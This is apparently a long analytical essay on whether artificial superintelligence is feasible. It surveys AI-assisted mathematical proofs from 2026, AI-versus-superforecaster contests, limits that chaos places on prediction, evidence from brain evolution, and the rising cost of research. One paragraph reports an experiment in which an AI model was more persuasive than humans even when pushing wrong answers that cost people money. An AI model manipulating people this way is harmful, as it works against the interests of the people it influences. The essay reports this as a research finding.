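The last two steps use well-understood methods. The difficulty is in the first step, which combines several parts of modern number theory, including long chains of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a given *x*, a chain has about √*x* links. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of recent work on the Langlands programme, a network of connections between number theory and such functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a similar comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

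In March Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes this remark and adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. From the outline, a new connection seems more likely than a new type of mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the AlphaGo move that astonished professional Go players in 2016. But Move 37 was a single move that everyone could see, and nobody has yet identified a comparable step in the Riemann proof.

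Most of the proof was unnecessary, so its length is not good evidence of brute force. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. If the proof had worked by checking millions of separate cases, nobody could have shortened it so much in five days without a new argument.

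Alpöge also contributed to the proof. In an account summarised by Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together than of what the model could do alone.

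People had failed for 167 years, but that does not show they would have kept failing. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, so it is not yet evidence that a person could have found a proof first. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050.

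### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter comparison also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases. In 1956 John Milnor discovered seven-dimensional spheres, called exotic spheres, that match the ordinary one in the first sense but not the second. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. It had been the main unsettled case since 1982, when Michael Freedman answered the corresponding question without the smoothness requirement.

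In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an article on the site GeekRadar, reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

A disproof required both a candidate exotic sphere and a way to prove that it was exotic, so searching for candidates could not have settled the question alone. Topologists had proposed candidates for decades, and in 2010 Freedman and others used computers to test some of them. Proving that any candidate was exotic was harder, because the usual methods for recognising exotic four-dimensional spaces give no information about spheres. Specialists have not yet had time to judge how original the model's method for doing this is.

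### Elliptic curves and problems still open

AI has also broken records mainly by searching faster. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians study its solutions where *x* and *y* are fractions. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

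Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026, and that others have since reached 32. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and a leading figure in the search, estimates that he and others have examined about 10<sup>19</sup> curves. Only three are known to have rank 32 or more.

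All the new records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. As the mathematician Andrej Dujella told Quanta Magazine, AI is a real participant, but a person constructed the object that makes the records possible. Li has since found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the searchers have improved the method a little. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and Blair Butler, one of the record holders, thinks progress on this question needs "some kind of genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank, but the weekly records did not come.

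The elliptic curve search is the kind of result sceptics would expect from machines. It raised the record rank by three in a few months, after people had raised it by one in 18 years, but it made no progress on the deeper question. The proof of local smoothing fits that expectation less well, because it settled its problem in every dimension at once.

AI has so far failed to solve many other problems, including more than 3,600 of those OpenAI's model attempted before its October release. Aaronson now considers P versus NP the most important open problem in mathematics. Such failures are weak evidence of a limit near human level, because people have failed at the same problems. They may also be temporary, since Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August but helped to prove it in November.

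### Whether models can form new concepts

Most of these results are compatible with the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human ideas cannot form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues credit the argument to Lerchner, who holds that models get their concepts from their training data. On this view, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would never arrive at the theory of relativity, however long it ran.

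That may be true, but the example is unfair to the model. Albert Einstein relied on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light, experiments on the speed of light and, for gravity, Riemann's geometry. A person who had read only texts from before Newton would not have arrived at relativity either. A fairer test would be to train a model on everything written before 1900 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The result might still be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than current models train on, so a failure might only show a lack of data. A success would be suspect if the training data included any later text.

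Mathematics is a cleaner test of the abstraction barrier because it needs no new observations. None of the autumn's results has yet given mathematicians a concept as fruitful as the derivative or the group. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof is new, but mathematicians have used partial differential equations since the eighteenth century. The Riemann proof seems to connect theories that people had already built. A defender of the abstraction barrier can therefore accept every result above as a skillful combination of human concepts by the models.

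This defence makes the barrier less restrictive, though. The best mathematicians do much of their work by joining distant fields, and if models can do this better, the barrier leaves them a great deal of room above human level. The barrier would still matter for Genewein and colleagues' test, because ten thousand experts working for ten years might invent a concept that a model could not.

There is also some reason to doubt that the barrier is permanent. AlphaZero found chess ideas that grandmasters lacked, without learning from any human games. A model that trains on its own proof attempts, checked by computer, no longer depends only on human text. A new concept may also be hard to recognise at first. If the 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof contained a definition that mathematicians will one day teach to students, nobody would have found it yet.

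### Answers that a computer can check

A computer can check whether a proof written in Lean is valid, but most questions have no such test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

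A reliable check lets training reward the model only for attempts that work. After training, it makes repeated attempts useful by identifying the one success among many failures. Aaronson notes that by late November nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

The models have done much worse at open-ended mathematical tasks, such as writing an illuminating explanation, which no program can check. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years,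 says that OpenAI's proof reads like the work of someone on psychedelics. After an AI system settled the Jacobian conjecture, Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one could check the answer, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Claude helped shorten the formal proof by a factor of more than 200 within days. A computer can check such work by counting the lines and testing whether the proof still works. Rubinstein wrote a readable guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

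Choosing questions is open-ended too. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply ask an expert for answers. If he is right, a machine that proves whatever people ask would still depend on their judgement about what is worth asking. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given new proofs. People could then at least judge models on their explanations, though no program could do the judging.

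Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it cannot produce one, and there are far too many possible proofs to test them all. The models must therefore have learned which lines of argument are promising. Sceptics about combinatorial explosion said machines would lack this kind of ability.

It is less clear how far that ability extends. ASI requires superhuman performance at nearly all kinds of thinking, and many important tasks offer only slow, noisy or disputed feedback. An architect can quickly check whether a roof will hold, but not whether people will enjoy living in the house. Some open-ended questions eventually get a definite answer, but it may come only once and too late to help the forecaster, as with a forecast of next year's election.

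## Forecasting and other tasks where the world is uncertain

Some sceptics argue that the unpredictability of the world limits what any thinker can achieve, and that people may already be close to the limit. A chess position contains everything a player needs to find the best move, but most practical problems, they say, are more like predicting next year's election, where nobody has all the facts that will decide the result. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala attributes a version of this argument to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who made it in 2016 in response to Bostrom's book. In this version, errors in a forecast accumulate over time and the number of possible futures grows exponentially, so past some point extra intelligence is of little use.

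The 2020 conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* supports this view with calculations. It treats prediction and planning as the main purpose of thinking and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better at them than people, however fast their hardware is.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A chaotic system follows exact rules, but any error in measuring its present state grows exponentially. The paper's simplest example is an object whose position *x*, in metres, changes once a second according to the rule

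new *x* = (old *x*)<sup>2</sup> − 1.9.

An object that starts at 0.5 moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and never settles into a repeating pattern. If someone measures the starting position to within an ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), their predictions are wrong by more than half after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to only 74 seconds. The finest measurement that physics allows is more than 10<sup>25</sup> times more accurate than the ångström measurement, but it extends the 49 seconds only about threefold.

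Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula. The time for which a forecast remains useful is

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/(*Cε*)),

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow, *δ* the largest acceptable error, *ε* the error in the first measurement and *C* a constant. The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the initial error buys two more days. Measurements a thousand times better, or about ten halvings, buy 20.

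Each improvement in measuring the real atmosphere would probably extend weather forecasts by less than the one before, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double within hours. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days and each later one added half as many as the one before, all the improvements together could never add more than ten days. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research from 2019 that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data.

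Machine-learned weather models have improved forecasts within this limit but have not clearly extended it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of measures up to ten days ahead, and produced each forecast in less than a minute. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported that GraphCast could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead if they adjusted its starting conditions. However, they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that another learned model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

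The horizon would limit an ASI too. But the predictor in the paper's example already knows the equation. Someone who had only a list of past positions would have to discover it first, and could hardly predict anything until then. A better thinker might improve its predictions far more by finding the equation than by measuring more precisely.

Many decisions also don't depend on the exact course of events. A crude measurement is enough to establish that the object in the example always stays between −2 and 2. An insurer makes money without knowing which houses will burn down.

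### Too many possible futures

The same paper argues that planning faces a combinatorial explosion even without chaos. Its evidence is an experiment with the chess engine Stockfish on 100 middlegame positions. The experiment compared the engine's choices with the three best moves from a search of 2<sup>34</sup> positions, which took about four hours. A search of 2<sup>23</sup> positions was as likely to agree with those moves as a search 128 times larger. Beyond about 2<sup>19</sup> positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time.

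This shows diminishing returns to searching with one engine's judgement, but not what better judgement would add, because the standard came from the same engine searching for longer. Small improvements in decisions may produce large improvements in results, since the paper also estimates that a player who found a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

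In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that an AI trying to remove every possible obstacle to running a factory would have to consider rust, hurricanes, software bugs, nesting birds and endless other problems. The remedies also interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but the metal can rust.

Heylighen is right that no computer could go through all the combinations, but learned judgement makes much of that search unnecessary, as it does in chess. He explains that language models learn from human writing which considerations are relevant, and factory managers learn what usually goes wrong. It is still an open question how much better an AI planner could be than a good manager.

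His point about information is harder to answer, because more reasoning cannot supply missing data. He argues that no system could predict exactly which person will commit which crime at which moment, since nobody has reliable data about people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment.

### Questions that missing data leave open

Collecting more data does not always help either. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use election polls to explain why. Let *r* be the share of people who answer a poll, *a* the candidate's support among them and *m* the support among people who do not answer. The candidate's true support is

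*ar* + *m*(1 − *r*).

The poll measures *a* and *r* but not *m*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached responded. Without further assumptions, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Polling a million more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range.

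Pollsters get a precise answer by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. A weaker assumption is more credible but gives a less precise answer. For example, if support among respondents and nonrespondents differed by at most five percentage points, Trump's true support would be between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent, so he may or may not have had a majority.

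Medical research has a similar gap, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a patient on a different drug. Random assignment largely solves this problem for groups of patients, but in real trials some patients stop taking the drug or lose contact with the researchers.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will be better than people at choosing credible assumptions about missing data. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill the gaps with invented values and rarely use methods that report a range of possible answers. They do not rule out that a different kind of AI might find an approach people cannot now imagine.

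Their mathematics is sound, and an ASI could not get around it by reasoning more about the same poll. Their doubt about AI is weaker, since it concerns how researchers build current systems. They also accept that a different kind of data, such as a follow-up study of people who did not respond, can close the gap. Finding such data takes ingenuity. In the 1850s the physician John Snow realised that two companies were supplying houses on the same London streets with water from different parts of the Thames. He compared cholera deaths among their customers, which gave him something close to an unplanned randomised trial. A better thinker might notice more opportunities of this kind.

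### Whether anyone can model a complex system

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that uncertainty rules out even human-level AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which is roughly this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
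2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that gives reliable predictions.
4. Therefore human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

Landgrebe and Smith support the third premise by pointing out that averages over time do not capture how a complex system behaves, and that its next step can depend on its whole history. Both properties violate assumptions of standard statistical models.

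Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that existing mathematics cannot model such systems perfectly, and do not prove that better mathematics is impossible. Perfection is also unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Rapaport also rejects the first premise, because a program can produce intelligent behaviour without copying how the brain produces it.

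These objections seem decisive. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and meteorologists can usefully predict it days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith also regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject without a predictive model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could deny that this is mastery, but they would need a reason other than the impossibility of modelling speakers.

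### Contests between AI and the best human forecasters

If unpredictability prevents any thinker from forecasting much better than humans, AI forecasters should catch up with the best people and then stop improving. Researchers can test this on questions about events that have not happened yet. Tests on past events are less reliable because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns, information about the outcome often leaks into them.

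The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
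|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Judging from the *p*-value and the size of the gap, the true difference could plausibly be about six points in either direction, so the result does not prove the teams were equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

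Bots have done better still in some contests open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

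ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the test combines questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, with questions generated from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

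In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

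Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. The objection is reasonable despite the company's commercial interest, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that earlier in 2026 superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. But its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028.

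The market questions may also leave little room for anyone to excel. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 human and AI entrants who had all received the current market price with each question. After adjusting for the number of entrants, none had clearly beaten that price, and 442 had done worse than if they had copied it.

Some AI developers say they beat the markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If prices were fair, any betting strategy would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this by luck. But many people bet on these markets, and those who lose seldom report it. The profits might also come from reacting to news faster than other traders rather than from better judgement.

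### The prediction of Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason, as Heylighen explains it, is that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove.

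The contest results so far fit their prediction about forecasting, since the best AI systems are roughly level with the best people. But AI would also be level with people for a while if it were about to surpass them, and the bots' score on Metaculus rose by almost 20 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the summer of 2026. If AI stayed at the human level for several more years, that would be better evidence of a ceiling.

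The scores alone do not show how much better a forecaster could do. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from uncertainty of this kind and how much comes from error that a better forecaster would avoid.

The evidence on persuasion leans against Narayanan and Kapoor but is limited. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct quiz answers while either a person or an AI model tried to influence them. The model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost people money. However, the human persuaders were paid volunteers rather than trained professionals, and the stakes were small.

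Sotala's objection to the wider argument is that even if prediction has limits, people may not be near them. In the tournaments that identified them, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Everyone faced the same world, so the difference must have come from the forecasters. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others.

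Sotala thinks an AI could forecast better than superforecasters. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. A sceptic can answer that superforecasters may already be near the limit of what can be predicted, so their lead over ordinary people is weak evidence that anyone could do much better than them. That may be true of elections, but weather forecasters had little skill beyond a day or two before they had computers, and now make useful forecasts about ten days ahead.

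### Waiting for experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes a different objection in The Technium's *Thinkism*. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

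Kelly accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people and help speed up science, but he denies that they would transform the world within days. His argument is therefore mostly about how soon an ASI could have large effects.

*Think Twice* (2013) replies that an AI could choose more useful experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. It adds that people often fail to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. A better thinker might learn as much from ten experiments as a worse one would from a thousand.

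Both sides have a point, because experiments take time however fast a machine thinks, but a machine that chooses them better may need fewer. Suppose a project requires ten experiments in sequence, each taking a year to run and another year of thought. People would finish in 20 years. A machine that thought instantly but chose the same experiments would still take ten years. A machine that thought no faster than people but needed only three well-chosen experiments would finish in six. Kelly's objection therefore counts more against a speed superintelligence than against a quality one.

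It also creates a difficulty for Genewein and colleagues' test, which requires an ASI to outdo ten years of expert work in perhaps a tenth of the time. If solving a problem requires a five-year medical trial, no machine could pass the test on that problem, however capable it was.

### Control and small advantages

An agent may be able to control a system it cannot predict. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

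The chaotic object from earlier shows how this can work. If *x* is exactly −0.96629…, the rule gives the same value again, so the object stays where it is. A deviation of 0.001 from this point grows to about 0.0019 a second later and keeps nearly doubling. But someone who can nudge the object once a second can cancel the deviation each time. They need to measure its position only roughly and predict its motion only one second ahead. Since the object wanders over most of its range, they can wait until it comes close to the point and then hold it there indefinitely. Computers keep some fighter aircraft stable in a similar way, by making constant small corrections.

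This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless, but it applies only where the agent can act on the system, and nobody can steer a hurricane yet. Control is also harder when other people try to push the same system in a different direction, as in markets and wars.

Small advantages also compound, as in the earlier example of the investor. In Branwen's chess example, an engine expected to win 94 per cent of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The same happens when each result is much less certain. Someone who wins 52 per cent of even bets has about a 62 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 bets and more than a 99.99 per cent chance after 10,000. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* similarly concedes that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds sooner than its rivals could dominate trading.

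An AI that was only slightly better than people at judging uncertain events could do much better over thousands of investments or medical decisions, because good and bad luck would tend to even out. It would have less of an advantage in a one-time decision, such as whether to go to war, where luck could outweigh its better judgment.

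## Returns to larger brains, more researchers and self-improvement

A machine that is slightly better than people might be close to the best that any machine could be. Each further step in intelligence may require more resources than the last and bring a smaller gain. Nobody has measured the resources required above the human level, so both sides argue from evidence below that level, such as the growth of the human brain and the productivity of research groups, and from mathematical models of machines that improve themselves.

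### Chimpanzee and human brains

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, chimpanzees about 28 billion and gorillas about 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The ratio of human to chimpanzee neurons is smaller in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that carries out much of our reasoning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons, and *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee's at 8 billion. The human cortex has the same layers and proportions of cell types as the cortex of other great apes, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that it simply has more modules.

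The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, about 1 per cent of the time since animals first had brains. Much of the growth in human brains since then may have come from small genetic changes, including changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes laboratory-grown tissue in which one phase of cell division lasted nearly five hours longer in human cells than in chimpanzee cells.

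In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) infers from this history that small changes to a brain can bring large gains, and that the gains did not shrink as human ancestors became more intelligent. Part of his argument concerns energy:

1. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise support the immune system or other organs.
2. Suppose a mutation lets a slightly smaller brain do the same work. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour the smaller brain and the saving in energy.
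3. The brains of human ancestors became larger instead, while their ways of thinking presumably improved.
4. Better ways of thinking must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, not less.

This is fairly good evidence that returns to intelligence had not already collapsed at the chimpanzee's level. However, the fourth step does not account for changes in how easily energy could be obtained. If cooking and meat made energy easier for human ancestors to get, larger brains could have been worth having even as their benefits diminished.

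Yudkowsky is cautious about the numbers because all the most impressive gains come from one species, and he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, not in size. Brain growth also seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. This could be because births became too difficult or because the benefits of intelligence levelled off.

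Brain size is a poor guide to ability. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of the elephant's are outside the cortex. Among people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, so it accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation.

Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, accepts that additional neurons bring diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Yet humans have driven many species to extinction and gone to the Moon, so a modest increase in intelligence can have enormous consequences even when returns to neurons diminish.

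### Chollet's argument from culture

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this reasoning overstates the importance of individual brains, because human intelligence lies mostly in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over the world. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in modern society, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. He expected better AI to come from civilisation as a whole.

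Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded. He objected that Chollet's argument would also show that humans cannot be much cleverer than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too. He also considered the range of human ability a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains share one basic design and none is 100 times larger than average. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries in games, books and teachers.

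The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but only where it can easily generate its own experience. Chollet's claim about high IQs is weaker, since a few people with unusual abilities, such as Isaac Newton, have had an enormous influence. But they also relied on what others had already discovered, so their lives don't show how much of that influence came from their brains and how much from culture.

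In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. Both groups got about 68 per cent of the tasks about objects and quantities right. On tasks that involved learning from others and understanding their goals, the children scored about 74 per cent and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent.

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on one another's discoveries, using a puzzle box with three stages, each dependent on the one before. One of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in about 30 hours, while in five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it in two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees worked mostly for themselves.

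These results support Chollet's claim that much of our advantage comes from learning from others. They also show that the ability to use culture depends partly on the brain, since both species were given the same box and only the children regularly built on each other's progress.

However, they weaken Yudkowsky's inference from brains. A small improvement in teaching or copying may have let knowledge build up over generations for the first time. If so, most of the difference between spacecraft and termite sticks comes from crossing a single threshold and is little evidence of what the next increase in intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky lists this difficulty among the questions he has to answer.

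Culture is less of an obstacle to ASI than Chollet suggests, because language models learn from it too. Genewein and colleagues point out that each generation of AI can train on the proofs, programs and other work of the one before. They add that human progress has recently depended on culture because genes change slowly, but engineers and AI systems can change a machine's design quickly.

### Kasparov against the World

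Chollet's view also suggests that many ordinary minds, suitably organised, can do whatever one exceptional mind can do. A chess game in 1999 tested something close to this. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people. They discussed their moves in a forum, received recommendations from four young experts, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

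Yudkowsky takes Kasparov's win over the World team as evidence that human minds combine badly. The team had thousands of times as much brain tissue as Kasparov, yet lost to one person who was somewhat more talented and practised than its best members. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which lets people share only a little of what they are thinking.

In his 2013 paper he argued more generally that, for a given amount of computing power, making minds faster or larger is worth more than adding minds, and designing them better is worth most. Extra minds help little when the steps of a task must be done in sequence. He added that no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output.

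The game is also evidence that many weaker players can together compete with a much stronger one. A club player with an Elo rating of 1,500 would score about one point in 2,400 games against Kasparov at his peak rating of 2,851. Together, the World's players kept the game balanced for most of its length, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. But the players contributed very unequally. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old master, organised much of the analysis, and a majority of voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. The crowd was useful mainly because it could find and check the ideas of a few strong players.

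A single game can't establish how well minds combine, especially since the players also used chess programs and Kasparov could read their public forum. But if a crowd gains so much less than its size suggests, a machine could outperform tens of thousands of experts without being tens of thousands of times as capable as one. An ASI made of billions of fast copies might likewise gain less than their number suggests. But Genewein and colleagues give one reason to expect machines to combine better than people: they could exchange information much faster. An AI chief executive, for example, could in effect talk to every employee.

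### The rising cost of research

There is a longer record of what additional researchers can achieve. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

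Genewein and colleagues reply that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones, who take years to train. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by postponing other work, or within weeks by installing more computers. They estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. At that rate, running 18 times as many copies in about 15 months would cost no more than running the original number does now. They think AI research will probably slow eventually as it gets harder, but automation may first speed it up dramatically.

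A single increase in the number of researchers would speed up progress only temporarily. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers suddenly rose 18-fold and research sped up in proportion, the next doubling would take about six weeks instead of two years, but later ones would take longer and longer. The next 21 doublings would take about 13 years instead of 43, and progress would then be back to its old pace.

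If the researchers were themselves AIs running on the chips, each doubling in chip power could also double the number of researchers, while the next doubling would require only about 14 per cent more of them. Research would then get faster even though ideas were getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures are therefore compatible with runaway improvement, although they show that human research has become less productive.

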